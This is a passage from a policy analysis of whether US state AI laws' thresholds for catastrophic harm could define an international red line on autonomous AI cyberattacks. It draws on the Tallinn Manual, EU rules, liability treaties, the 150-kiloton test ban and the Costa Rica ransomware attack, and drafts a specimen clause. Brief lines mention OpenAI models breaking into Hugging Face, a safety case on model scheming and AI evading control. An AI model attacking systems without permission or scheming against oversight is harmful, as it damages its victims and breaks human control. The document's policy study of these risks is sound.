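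Official statements are less specific still. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, named red lines as one of four priorities at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute. Delegations from 163 countries attended, but the main themes in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* are capacity, human rights, children and cooperation. On 23 November Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, well past the Global Call's deadline (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on "common baselines for frontier AI systems", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He did not propose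 a baseline for cyberattacks in either reported speech.

The United States and China have made a little more progress, though not towards a numerical threshold. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

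Two academics published more precise proposals shortly before the September summit. InternetUA, citing Reuters, reports that Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants only humans to decide whether to launch AI cyberattacks on another country's nuclear command systems or strategic infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would also give special protection to energy, finance and health care. He wants the two governments to define "meaningful human control" together, because they could otherwise use the same phrase while allowing their machines different amounts of freedom. Both proposals define the forbidden attack by its target and by who decides to launch it, so neither requires adding up the damage.

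None of these proposals sets a threshold in money or victims. International law offers many models for one, because governments have long had to separate serious harm from minor harm in other fields. Some rules use a general standard, some list factors to weigh, and some state a number.

### Scale and effects

The United Nations Charter forbids countries to use force against each other, and allows a country to defend itself by force against an "armed attack". Neither term has a numerical definition. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice used "scale and effects" to distinguish an armed attack from a "mere frontier incident". A few soldiers firing across a border would normally be a frontier incident and an invasion would be an armed attack, but the court didn't specify how many soldiers or deaths make an incident an armed attack.

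The *Tallinn Manual* applies this test to cyber operations. Independent legal experts wrote it at the invitation of a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia, and its second edition appeared in 2017. It is influential but binds no government. Under the manual, a cyber operation is a use of force when its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one. The comparison is easy if a hacker opens a dam, floods a village and drowns its residents, because bombing the dam would have done the same.

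For harder cases, the manual suggests eight factors that governments are likely to consider:

| Factor | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Severity | How much harm the operation did, how widely and for how long |
| Immediacy | How quickly the harm followed |
| Directness | How closely the operation and the harm are connected |
| Invasiveness | How far the operation intruded into protected systems |
| Measurability | How easily anyone can quantify the effects |
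| Military character | Whether it was linked to military operations |
| State involvement | How closely a government was involved |
| Presumptive legality | Whether international law generally permits acts of that kind, such as spying or economic pressure |

Severity matters most. The experts thought that any non-trivial physical harm to people or property would alone be enough for an attack to qualify, and that mere inconvenience never would be. An attack is also more likely to qualify if its effects are clear and countable, because a government that can document the harm has a stronger case. This could favour a victim with good records over one that suffered just as much but kept poorer records.

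The experts disagreed about whether a cyber operation that causes a major international stock exchange to crash could amount to an armed attack. Some thought financial loss alone could not qualify, while others thought the consequences could be catastrophic enough. There is similar uncertainty over lost profits under SB 53, but the answer on armed attacks could determine whether a country may respond with military force.

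### France and the Netherlands on economic harm

Both countries published their views in 2019. The Dutch foreign minister wrote to parliament in July that a cyber operation with a very serious financial or economic impact might qualify as a use of force. He was more cautious about armed attacks, noting that governments had not agreed on whether an attack could qualify if it killed nobody and destroyed nothing but had very serious non-material consequences.

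France went further in a paper its Ministry of the Armies published in September, stating that a cyberattack could be an armed attack if it caused "substantial loss of life or considerable physical or economic damage". The ministry's examples include a failure of critical infrastructure that could paralyse large parts of the country's activity. France therefore accepts that economic damage can justify self-defence, while the Netherlands accepts only that it might breach the ban on force.

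The Jaguar Land Rover attack is a useful test of the French wording, although criminals carried it out and no government is known to have ordered it. The estimated £1.9 billion loss was less than 0.1% of the UK's annual output. The attack halted production at one manufacturer and hurt thousands of its suppliers without paralysing the economy. A lawyer could call the damage "considerable", but the French examples suggest that the word means much greater damage.

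France also has a rule for grouping attacks. Cyberattacks that are each too small to be an armed attack can together count as one if their combined effects are grave enough. The attacks must be coordinated and come from the same entity or from entities acting together. This rule is much closer to the "scheme, or course of conduct" wording that California deleted from SB 53 than to the "single incident" wording it kept.

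Neither government named an amount, and both have reasons not to. If France announced that it would treat a €20 billion loss as an armed attack, an enemy could plan an attack that would cause €15 billion in losses. France might also have to explain why it did not respond to a loss of €21 billion. But without a stated amount, nobody knows in advance which attacks cross the line, and a government accused of crossing it can always argue that the effects were not serious enough.

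### The European Union's list of factors

In May 2019 the European Union adopted rules that let it freeze the assets of people and organisations responsible for cyberattacks from outside the bloc, and ban those people from entering it. The rules apply only to attacks with a "significant effect", or attempted attacks with a potentially significant effect. They define a cyberattack as unauthorised access to information systems, interference with systems or data, or interception of data, whereas SB 53 does not define the term.

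To decide whether an effect is significant, the Council of the European Union, which represents the member governments, can consider any of these factors:

- the scope, scale, impact or severity of the disruption, including disruption of essential services, public order or public safety
- the number of people and organisations affected
- the number of member countries concerned
- the amount of economic loss, for example from large-scale theft of money or intellectual property
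- the economic benefit to the attacker
- the amount or nature of the stolen data
- the nature of any commercially sensitive data that the attacker accessed

The list has no minimum figures and no weights. An attack can qualify because it hit many small organisations in several countries, even if no single victim lost much. Stolen data counts whether or not the owner has lost property, which is a difficult question under SB 53. The attacker's profit also counts, though none of the state laws includes it.

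The Council first used the rules in July 2020, against six people and three organisations. The attacks included NotPetya, which was hugely destructive, and a 2018 attempt to hack the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, which Dutch authorities stopped. The Council held four of the six people, all Russian military intelligence officers, responsible for that attempt. A rule that required a fixed minimum of actual damage could not have covered both NotPetya and the failed hack.

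This flexibility depends on having someone to apply the list. The Council decides each case, and every member government must agree. Two attacks with the same losses could lead to different results because one government doesn't want to offend the country that sponsored one of them. The list also helps companies much less than it helps the Council, because a company trying to work out in advance whether an attack would be "significant" can't know which factor the governments will emphasise.

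### The European Union's reporting thresholds

The EU uses actual numbers in a separate law about reporting. Its NIS2 directive of 2022 requires important companies and public bodies to report significant cyber incidents. In October 2024 the European Commission adopted a regulation that defines "significant" for digital businesses such as cloud providers, data centres, online marketplaces, search engines and social networks. An incident qualifies if it meets any one of several criteria, including these:

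- It has caused, or could cause, a direct financial loss to the company of more than €500,000 or 5 percent of its annual turnover, whichever is lower.
- It has caused, or could cause, a person's death or considerable damage to a person's health.
- It has exposed trade secrets to theft, or could do so.
- Someone has broken in, apparently with malicious intent, in a way that could severely disrupt the company's operations.

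A small company with a turnover of €4 million must therefore report a loss above €200,000, while a very large company must report one above €500,000. Particular services have further criteria. For example, a cloud provider must report if its service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, which is easy to check.

These thresholds are far lower than the billion dollars and 50 people in the state laws because they trigger a report to national authorities, which want to help the victim and warn others quickly. The company must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A threshold that is too low mainly creates extra paperwork.

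The Commission also answered several questions that SB 53 leaves open. Under the regulation's introductory text, financial loss includes forgone revenue, overtime, compensation to customers, and fees for lawyers and forensic investigators, but not administrative fines or the ordinary costs of running the business. A company that doesn't know the exact loss must estimate it. Because an incident qualifies if it "is capable of causing" the loss or death, the company can't wait until the total loss is known before it reports.

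Incidents that are too small to report individually count as one if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together exceed the financial threshold. For example, a cloud provider that loses €300,000 to an intrusion in March and another €300,000 in June through the same unrepaired flaw must report a single €600,000 incident. The rule combines losses only within one company. If an AI system steals from 2,000 companies, each company assesses its own loss, and the regulation doesn't require anyone to calculate the total.

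The directive defines a significant incident in general terms, as one that causes severe operational disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. The regulation sets specific figures for a limited group of businesses, and the Commission can revise those figures without amending the directive. Carmakers come under the directive but not this regulation, so a German manufacturer in Jaguar Land Rover's position would have to apply the general wording, along with any national guidance.

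### Sums of money in liability treaties

A treaty that states a sum of money has to specify a currency, and inflation gradually reduces the sum's value. Treaties on accident compensation have dealt with both problems for almost a century.

The Warsaw Convention of 1929 limited what airlines owed for injured passengers and lost cargo. To avoid depending on any one country's money, its drafters stated the limits in gold francs, each worth a fixed weight of gold. This worked until governments stopped fixing an official price for gold in the 1970s. Courts then had to choose between the old official price and the much higher market price, which produced very different limits. In *TWA v. Franklin Mint* (1984), the US Supreme Court upheld a cargo limit of $9.07 a pound, based on the last official price.

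Newer treaties use the special drawing right (SDR), the International Monetary Fund's unit of account. Its value comes from a basket of five currencies: the dollar, euro, renminbi, yen and pound. If the dollar falls sharply, the SDR falls much less, because the other currencies partly offset the drop.

The Montreal Convention of 1999, which has largely replaced the Warsaw rules, set a threshold of 100,000 SDRs per passenger. Up to that amount, an airline must pay proven damages for death or injury even if it was not at fault. A court converts the sum into its own currency at the rate on the day of judgment. Every five years, the International Civil Aviation Organization checks inflation in the countries whose currencies make up the SDR. If prices have risen by more than 10 percent since the last revision, it announces a new figure. That figure takes effect six months later unless a majority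 of the member countries object within three months.

The figure has risen three times:

> 100,000 SDRs (1999) → 113,100 (2009) → 128,821 (2019) → 151,880 (2024)

No government had to sign or ratify a new treaty for any of these increases. If the treaty had kept the original 100,000 SDRs, it would now offer passengers about a third less protection.

The 1992 convention on oil pollution from tankers uses a slower method that leaves more room for judgement. A committee of the International Maritime Organization can vote by a two-thirds majority to raise the limits on a shipowner's liability, and the increase binds every member unless at least a quarter of them object in time. The convention restricts the size of any increase, so governments know when they join how high the limits could go. After the tanker *Erika* sank off Brittany in December 1999, the committee voted to raise the limit for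 the largest ships from 59.7 million to 89.77 million SDRs. The change took effect in November 2003, nearly four years after the wreck.

These treaties show that countries can agree on a sum, express it in a neutral unit and keep it up to date. But the sums limit compensation, so an airline doesn't break the Montreal Convention when a passenger's damages exceed 151,880 SDRs, and no government accuses another of cheating if a court gets the total slightly wrong.

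### The 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, an arms control treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974, used a number to define what it prohibited. It banned underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, equal to the explosive force of 150,000 tons of TNT, or about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither country ratified the treaty until 1990, but both announced in 1976 that they would respect the limit.

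The negotiators knew that weapon designers can't predict yields exactly. A device designed for 145 kilotons might produce 155. The two governments therefore agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, but either side could ask for consultations about them.

Measuring the other side's tests was much harder. American scientists estimated Soviet yields from seismic waves recorded thousands of kilometres away. A larger explosion produces a larger seismic magnitude, but the magnitude also depends on the rock beneath the test site. The United States had tested most of its weapons in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the signal. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, sits on older, colder rock that transmits the waves better, so the same bomb produced a larger magnitude there.

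Formulas that the seismologist John Murphy published for the two sites show how much this matters:

> Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)
>
> Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The first formula gives a magnitude of about 6.08 for a test of exactly 150 kilotons at Semipalatinsk. An analyst who put that magnitude into the Nevada formula would get about 460 kilotons and conclude that a legal test was about three times the limit. American analysts corrected for the difference, but they disagreed for years about the size of the correction.

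In January 1984 the Reagan administration reported to Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty, but conceded that the evidence was ambiguous. It repeated the accusation in later reports. The Soviet government denied it and accused the United States of exceeding the limit. Official American estimates at the time were uncertain by about a factor of two, so a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been anywhere from 75 to 300. Many seismologists outside the government thought the correction was too small and that the Soviet Union was probably complying. The CIA lowered its estimates in 1986, and Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that the measurements were consistent with Soviet compliance.

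The treaty required each side to give the other geological data about its test sites and the yields of some past tests, so that analysts could calibrate their formulas and reduce the uncertainty. But the exchange was due only after ratification, and the uncertainty helped to block it because the Reagan administration refused to seek ratification until verification improved.

The two governments broke this deadlock with a joint experiment in 1988. Each let the other's scientists measure one nuclear test at its own site, in Nevada in August and at Semipalatinsk in September. The Americans used a method called CORRTEX, in which a cable is lowered into a hole beside the bomb and the shock wave crushes it from the bottom up. Instruments at the surface record how quickly the cable shortens. This gives the speed of the shock wave, from which scientists can calculate the yield to within about 30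 percent. Having a reliable yield for a test at Semipalatinsk also let seismologists check their formula for that site.

In June 1990, the two presidents signed a new verification protocol that made measurements like those in the experiment a routine right. A country planning a test above 35 kilotons had to let the other side's inspectors examine the site and take rock samples. Above 50 kilotons, the inspectors could also measure the yield on site with cables like those in the experiment, or record the explosion at three seismic stations inside the testing country. Because these rights began far below the 150-kiloton limit, a country could not escape inspection by declaring that a test would be just within the limit, and inspectors' instruments would usually be in place if a weapon turned out more powerful than planned.

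The protocol is many times longer than the treaty, whose central rule fits in one sentence. Both took effect in December 1990, two months after the last Soviet nuclear test, so American inspectors never used their new rights on a Soviet explosion.

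## Whether the state wording could be adapted for an international red line

An argument for borrowing the state wording needs four premises:

1. Proposals for red lines on AI cyberattacks lack a measure of severity.
2. The state laws supply one that three legislatures have enacted.
3. Wording that triggers a duty to disclose a risk can also define something that governments forbid.
4. Different governments could agree on whether an attack had crossed the line.

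If all of these are true, negotiators could start from the states' definition of catastrophic risk. The hardest part is getting governments to agree, as the 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica shows.

### Has anyone proposed it?

No author appears to have proposed or rejected putting the state wording into a treaty. The nearest example is an outside review of Google DeepMind's safety claims, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). The reviewers had to define "severe harm" because the company had not. They looked at New York's RAISE Act and a British security agency's harm levels, then settled on more than $1 billion of economic impact, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The two standards were close on money, but the British one started at 101 deaths, so the reviewers kept New York's $1 billion and dropped its threshold of 50 people.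 They also replaced property damage with economic impact. Negotiators from different countries might well make the same changes.

Three other papers come close to this idea, but none takes it up. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the state definitions with the European Union's, but offers the state laws as a blueprint for a federal law. *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda from the French Center for AI Safety, calls for legally precise treaty language and suggests adapting two existing draft treaties. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews treaty proposals and makes its own, in which duties depend on the computing power used in training, not on an amount of harm.

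### Do red lines need a measure of severity?

Existing red lines mostly lack numerical thresholds for harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes their thresholds as "largely qualitative and/or capability-based", and the Beijing statement from IDAIS refers to "serious financial losses" without giving an amount. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) grades harm on a scale from 0 to 1, but its scores are illustrative, and two governments that disagreed about a loss would probably disagree about its score too.

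But red lines might not need such a measure. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the international debate is mostly about capabilities. Under that approach, developers would have to show before release that a model lacks a particular dangerous ability. A model that can shut down a well-defended power grid by itself has such an ability, regardless of how much the blackout would cost.

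Negotiators drafting a rule against certain AI capabilities would still have to choose which ones to forbid. They could leave out the ability to knock a small shop's website offline, for example, because the harm would be small. They therefore need a way to measure severity, though the rule's text wouldn't have to include it.

### How much three enactments prove

The state wording has passed three legislatures and survived lobbying and legal review, which no red-line proposal has done. But New York and Illinois copied California's wording, so their votes show that it was acceptable but are little evidence of whether $1 billion is the right amount.

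All three states are also in the same rich country. CSIS finds that the same companies, academics and campaigners shaped the American and European rules, and that voices from the Global South were "conspicuously absent". Even so, the EU uses a much lower threshold. Developers there must report "serious incidents", which CSIS says include a single death or a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A European negotiator could reasonably ask why an attack that kills 40 people should not cross an international red line.

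A government may want to know about a single death from an AI cyberattack without treating it as a treaty breach. High thresholds also make a treaty easier to sign because they restrict less.

### From disclosure to prohibition

A prohibition could use SB 53's figures but not the definition around them, which covers a "foreseeable and material risk" of harm. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a larger attack of the same kind is hard to call unforeseeable, so a treaty that banned every foreseeable and material risk might outlaw several leading models at once.

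A ban that used SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk would also give companies, and governments that want their companies to succeed, a strong reason to conclude that a risk was not material. A large developer that finds a catastrophic risk complies with SB 53 by disclosing it, but under the ban, disclosing it would mean admitting a violation.

Supporters of borrowing the state wording can reply that SB 1047, the first RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all attach similar thresholds to bans or suspensions. Those provisions are useful as drafting examples, but none has taken effect, so there is no evidence yet of how they work in practice.

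*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that some thresholds should trigger stronger risk management rather than an immediate halt. A red line could use the states' amounts of harm, but it would have to forbid something more definite than a material risk, such as an actual attack or a capability that evaluators can test.

### The exclusion for government activity

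SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA, excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". This makes sense in a state law because US states generally cannot regulate federal operations. The equivalent in a treaty would exclude the lawful activity of any national government. Since each government decides under its own law what its armed forces and spies may do, the treaty would restrain companies and criminals but not the governments that signed it. For example, a military unit could release an unsupervised AI system against another country's banks and remain exempt if its own country's law authorised the operation.

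*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* covers the conduct this exclusion would protect. It defines an autonomous cyber weapon as a system that chooses its own targets and actions within limits a state has authorised, without real-time human approval of each engagement.

Interpreting "lawful" to mean lawful under international law would not help much. Governments would first have to decide whether the operation was an illegal use of force, and the tests for that set no numerical thresholds either.

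Many governments would resist losing the exclusion. Participants at The Future Society's London meeting expected governments and AI companies to cite national security and claim that superficial human oversight was enough to escape a red line. They also warned that national laws could add carve-outs to any international agreement.

But the states' cyberattack clause covers only unsupervised attacks above the severity threshold. Few military planners want to cause that much harm with a weapon nobody is controlling, so a government that gave up its exclusion would lose less than it might fear. Drafters could also base an exemption on the target instead of the attacker. If the red line protected only civilian systems, governments could still use AI weapons against military ones, and their diplomats would not have to defend a rule that exempts the governments that wrote it.

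### The attack on Costa Rica

On 17 April 2022, ransomware began to disable the Costa Rican government's computers, and a second wave followed on 31 May. CCDCOE's *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*, an entry in an online guide to cyber law, counts 27 public institutions among the targets. It names two gangs as suspects, Conti for the first wave and Hive for the second, both reportedly based in Russia. No public evidence suggests that an AI model carried out either attack.

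The credit-rating company Moody's (2022) reported in *FAQ on the sovereign credit implications of recent cyberattacks* that the finance ministry could not collect taxes or process import duties digitally, and that hospitals lost access to patient records. At one point the disruption affected 7 percent of appointments. Conti demanded $10 million, then doubled the demand when the government refused to pay. It also urged the public to overthrow the government. The new president, Rodrigo Chaves, declared a national emergency on 8 May.

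The best-known estimate of the cost appears in a World Bank book. Vergara Cobos (2024), in *Cybersecurity Economics for Emerging Markets*, put it at about 2.4 percent of Costa Rica's annual GDP, the value of everything the country produces in a year. A note in the book gives the calculation, which comes from a university teaching case by Datta and Acton:

> $30 million a day × 56 days = $1.68 billion

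The book gives the total as $1.6 billion. *The Role of Cybersecurity in Economic Performance* (Vergara Cobos, Cakir and colleagues, 2024) uses the same total but gives it as 2.3 percent of GDP.

Both inputs are open to dispute. The 56 days end on 11 June, but the customs system stayed closed until 24 June, according to EY's *Costa Rica reopens Customs Information System* (2022). Moody's cited local reports that businesses in international trade were losing about $38 million a day. Using that figure until customs reopened gives a much larger total:

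> $38 million a day × 69 days = $2.62 billion

The Record's *Conti ransomware attack was aimed at destabilizing government transition* reported that one exporters' union estimated a loss of $200 million on a single day in April. Five days of such losses would total $1 billion.

Other assessments were far lower. World Politics Review put the government's own losses at "hundreds of millions of dollars", some of which it would recover as systems came back. Moody's expected the economic costs to be "relatively small" and kept its 2022 growth forecast at 4.0 percent. If the country had permanently lost 2.4 percent of a year's output, growth would have fallen to about 1.5 percent.

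These assessments partly measure different things. Moody's reported that nonperishable goods were stuck in ports for 20 to 25 days. An importer whose goods arrived three weeks late might have missed sales in May but made most of them in June. Multiplying a daily loss figure by the length of the shutdown counts the missed May sales without subtracting those recovered in June.

On a narrow reading of SB 53, even the highest total would probably fall below the threshold, because nearly all of it is lost or delayed trade. The property damage was mainly the cost of cleaning about 3,000 finance ministry computers and rebuilding systems.

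### A fixed sum or a share of GDP

The Jaguar Land Rover attack cost about $2.55 billion, more than the attack on Costa Rica. But the Costa Rican attack cost a much larger share of national income, 2.4 percent by the World Bank's figure, compared with less than 0.1 percent for the Jaguar Land Rover attack.

The table uses rounded figures for GDP. Costa Rica's is the amount implied by the World Bank book.

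| Country | Annual GDP | $1 billion as a share of GDP | 1 percent of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $30 trillion | 0.003 percent | $300 billion |
| United Kingdom | $3.7 trillion | 0.03 percent | $37 billion |
| Costa Rica | $67 billion | 1.5 percent | $670 million |
| Tuvalu | $60 million | About 1,700 percent | $600,000 |

Neither measure works for every country. A fixed limit of $1 billion gives Tuvalu no protection from financial harm, because it is more than 16 times the country's annual national income. Under a limit of 1 percent of GDP, an attack could cost Americans $250 billion without breaching a treaty, while one that cost a single Tuvaluan company $700,000 would breach it.

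A combined rule avoids most of these problems. An attack could qualify if it caused more than $1 billion in losses worldwide or cost any one country more than 1 percent of its GDP. The GDP test could have a minimum loss of perhaps $14 million, to exclude ordinary crimes against very small countries. The worldwide test can also cover attacks that spread across many countries without costing any of them 1 percent of GDP.

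The casualty threshold should not vary with the size of the country. If it rose with population, the same 60 deaths would cross the red line in Costa Rica but not in India, which no Indian government could accept.

### Disputes over loss and attribution

The Costa Rican estimates range from "relatively small" to well over $2 billion, even though nobody was being accused of breaking a treaty. An accusation would give the victim's government a reason to prefer the high figure and the suspect's government a reason to prefer the low one. A victim might also want to understate its losses to reassure lenders, and Costa Rica was borrowing from the International Monetary Fund at the time.

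Vergara Cobos and colleagues warn that data from government agencies and security companies may be politically or commercially biased, which is one reason they built their study on news reports. That method is useful for counting incidents but much less useful for measuring the cost of one attack.

An independent panel of economists could publish a range of estimates, and a treaty could count an attack as a breach only if the low end exceeded the limit. This rule would protect governments from false accusations, but it would also let off some guilty ones, since a panel that gave weight to the lower Costa Rican assessments might put the low end of its range below $670 million.

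Even if states agreed completely on the size of the loss, they would still have to identify the attacker. According to The Tico Times' *Costa Rica President on Cyberattack* (2022), Chaves said in May 2022 that people inside Costa Rica were collaborating with Conti, but he gave no details, citing national security. The suspected gangs were reportedly in Russia. With an AI attack, the model's developer might be in a third country and the servers in a fourth. Investigators would also have to show that the model had acted without supervision, and the best records would often belong to a company whose government did not want to share them.

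The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggest an international verification body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. That agency mainly inspects nuclear facilities whose locations governments have declared. A similar body could test declared AI models, but it would have much more trouble tracing attackers who were hiding.

Governments sometimes act together on disputed evidence, as the European Union's sanctions show, but those sanctions needed only the agreement of the governments imposing them. Findings would be rare under a treaty that required the suspect to accept them. The fourth premise is therefore weak for individual accusations, though friendly governments might agree often enough to coordinate a response.

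### Does a limit permit everything below it?

Suppose a treaty forbids AI cyberattacks that cause more than $1 billion of loss, and a government's AI system causes $900 million of loss abroad. The government's diplomats could point out that the countries that negotiated the treaty considered how much harm to forbid and chose a higher figure, an argument they could not make without the treaty.

The argument is legally weak. A statute that sets a longer sentence for thefts above $10,000 does not legalise smaller thefts, and a red line would likewise leave ordinary criminal law and existing international rules in force. The treaty could say so explicitly.

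The political effect of a threshold is harder to prevent. After the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, both kept testing below the limit, and the limit helped make those tests look normal. Cyberattacks that cause less than $1 billion in damage could also come to look normal if other governments reserved their strongest protests for larger ones.

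Cyberattackers have much less control over the size of the result than bomb testers do. Self-spreading malware aimed at one country can shut down companies on other continents. A government that planned $900 million of damage would run a serious risk of causing $2 billion, so the limit should also discourage some attacks planned to fall just below it. The objection is a good reason to state that smaller attacks remain illegal, and to set the figure low enough that very destructive attacks don't seem tolerable. It is a weaker reason to have no figure, because without one governments can still describe an attack as less than "serious".

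### A specimen clause

The following draft is meant to deal with these problems. It gives amounts in special drawing rights (SDRs), which some liability treaties also use. At 2025 exchange rates, 700 million SDRs is about $1 billion and 10 million is about $14 million.

> **1.** Each government shall not carry out a severe AI cyberattack, and shall take all reasonable measures to prevent anyone on its territory from carrying one out.
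>
> **2.** A severe AI cyberattack is one in which an AI system, without the owner's permission, alters, deletes or blocks access to civilian computers or data, selects targets without a person's informed approval of each one, and causes:
>
> (a) death or serious physical injury to more than 50 people;
>
> (b) financial loss of more than 700 million SDRs worldwide; or
>
> (c) financial loss in any one country of more than 1 percent of its annual GDP and more than 10 million SDRs.
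>
> **3.** Financial loss means stolen assets, the cost of repair and response, and income that victims do not later recover. It excludes falls in the price of shares and other traded assets.
>
> **4.** Acts within 12 months count as one attack if they follow from the same instruction or the same loss of control.
>
> **5.** An independent panel shall publish a range for the harm. An attack exceeds a limit in paragraph 2 only if the bottom of the range exceeds that limit.
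>
> **6.** Nothing in this article makes a smaller attack lawful.

| Element of the state definition | In the specimen clause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on developers | Changed to duties on governments | Governments are the parties to a treaty, and can regulate developers themselves |
| "Foreseeable and material risk" | Dropped | Too uncertain for a prohibition |
| Frontier model | Changed to any AI system | A small model that causes this much harm is no less dangerous |
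| "Cyberattack", undefined | Defined | The wording resembles California's school law and leaves out spying, which governments are unlikely to give up |
| Any target | Changed to civilian targets | Replaces the exclusion for government activity |
| "No meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Changed to no informed approval of each target | Easier to check, and harder to satisfy with a token human |
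| More than 50 people | Kept, with injuries limited to physical ones | Already a clear number, while psychological injury would invite disputes |
| More than $1 billion | Kept as a sum in SDRs, with a share of GDP added | Avoids dependence on one currency and protects small economies |
| Damage to, or loss of, property | Changed to financial loss | Covers shutdowns such as Costa Rica's |
| Exclusion for lost equity value | Kept and widened | Prices fall for many reasons, and owners of bonds or Bitcoin raise the same problem as shareholders |
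| "Single incident" | Changed to connected acts within 12 months | Stops an attacker from dividing one campaign into many small thefts |
| Material contribution | Dropped | The AI system carries out the attack itself |
| Lawful government activity | Dropped | A treaty has to bind the governments that sign it |
| Exclusions for public information and other software | Dropped | They mainly concern models that give advice or play a minor part |
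| Weapons assistance and evasion of control | Dropped as separate routes | Other articles could cover them |

The new test of human involvement comes from the definition of an autonomous cyber weapon. If a criminal orders an AI system to attack a country's government and the system picks the ministries, the clause applies, even though a court might find that the criminal supervised the system enough for the attack to fall outside SB 53. The clause does not apply if a person with accurate information approves each ministry in turn, so some attacks that people direct closely are still left to ordinary criminal law.

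Paragraph 4 limits what harm the panel can add together, which the first RAISE Act did not do. Without the limit, total damage worldwide could cross the red line every year without any one party being responsible. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists, said that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more each year than the $20 billion the study treated as catastrophic.

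### Applying the clause

Suppose an AI system had carried out the attack on Costa Rica after a gang gave it a single order. The system would have blocked civilian computers and chosen which institutions to attack, so whether it crossed the red line would depend only on how much harm it did. There is no sign that the attack killed or seriously injured more than 50 people.

If the initial loss was $1.68 billion, whether the attack breaches a limit depends on how much income the victims later recovered. The attack exceeds the worldwide limit if they recovered less than about 40 percent, and exceeds 1 percent of Costa Rica's GDP if they recovered less than about 60 percent. The share of GDP therefore gives the country considerably more protection than the fixed sum, but it does not guarantee a breach. If the panel thought that victims might have recovered two-thirds of their losses, the bottom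 of its range would be about $560 million and there would be no breach.

This result would change little if the panel treated the two waves as separate attacks. Moody's linked the customs shutdown to Conti and the loss of patient records to Hive, so most of the trade losses would still belong to the first wave.

To hold Russia responsible for gangs on its territory, Costa Rica would have to show that the Russian government had failed to take reasonable measures against them. This would require evidence of what the government knew.

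NotPetya is easier to classify. If an AI system had carried out the same attack, it would have chosen all its civilian targets after a single release, without anyone approving them. Vergara Cobos reports that customers of the affected firms lost more than $7.3 billion, four times the initial fall in the firms' own profits. Even if the panel ignored the customers, the firms lost about $1.8 billion in profits, so the attack would exceed the worldwide limit under almost any method of counting losses.

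The American and British governments blamed Russia's military for NotPetya, and Russia denied it. Under a treaty that kept an exclusion for lawful government activity, Russia could have admitted the attack and still claimed the exemption. The specimen clause removes that exemption, but a state could still deny that it carried out an attack.

### The number as a line or as a reference harm

A threshold based on casualties or financial losses can confirm a breach only after the damage is done. Such a rule can still deter attacks, as laws against arson deter people from setting fires. But red lines are supposed to prevent disasters, and the threat of later punishment deters less when a developer has lost control of its model, because the developer may not have decided to attack anyone.

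Negotiators could also treat a $1 billion attack as a reference harm, agree how often they would tolerate one, and use that rate to set a limit on model capabilities. *AI Red Lines* recommends deriving capability thresholds from an acceptable level of risk in this way. It cites civil aviation, where regulators allow a catastrophic system failure about once in a billion flight hours.

Suppose governments accept one attack above $1 billion every 100 years. With the same assumptions as in the earlier example, 200 serious attempts a year and 1 percent of successful attacks costing that much, the highest acceptable success rate is:

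> 0.01 attacks a year ÷ (200 × 0.01) = 0.005, or 0.5 percent

Evaluators could test this before release by giving the model realistic practice networks to attack. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 0.5 percent, they would need about 600 independent attempts without a single success:

> 0.995^600 ≈ 0.05

| | $1 billion as the line | $1 billion as the reference harm |
|---|---|---|
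| What the treaty forbids | An attack that causes the loss | Releasing or using a model that exceeds the derived limit |
| When a breach becomes clear | Months or years after the attack | Before release, if the tests are sound |
| Main evidence | Victims' losses and the attacker's identity | Results of agreed tests |
| Main dispute | The facts of one attack | The assumptions behind the limit |

A limit based on the reference harm is only as good as its assumptions. For example, if 0.1 percent of successful attacks would cost more than $1 billion, the permitted success rate rises from 0.5 to 5 percent. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which tries to put companies' cyber thresholds on a common basis, has the same weakness. It takes the size of existing harm from estimates of worldwide cybercrime and the evidence about models from tests on practice networks, but the steps connecting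 the two remain "calibration assumptions".

Still, governments would argue about those assumptions once, before anyone was accused, and could revise them later, whereas they would have to argue about losses again after every attack, with a particular government's reputation at stake. A capability limit also does not depend on finding the attacker, because the government that licensed the model would be responsible for its release.

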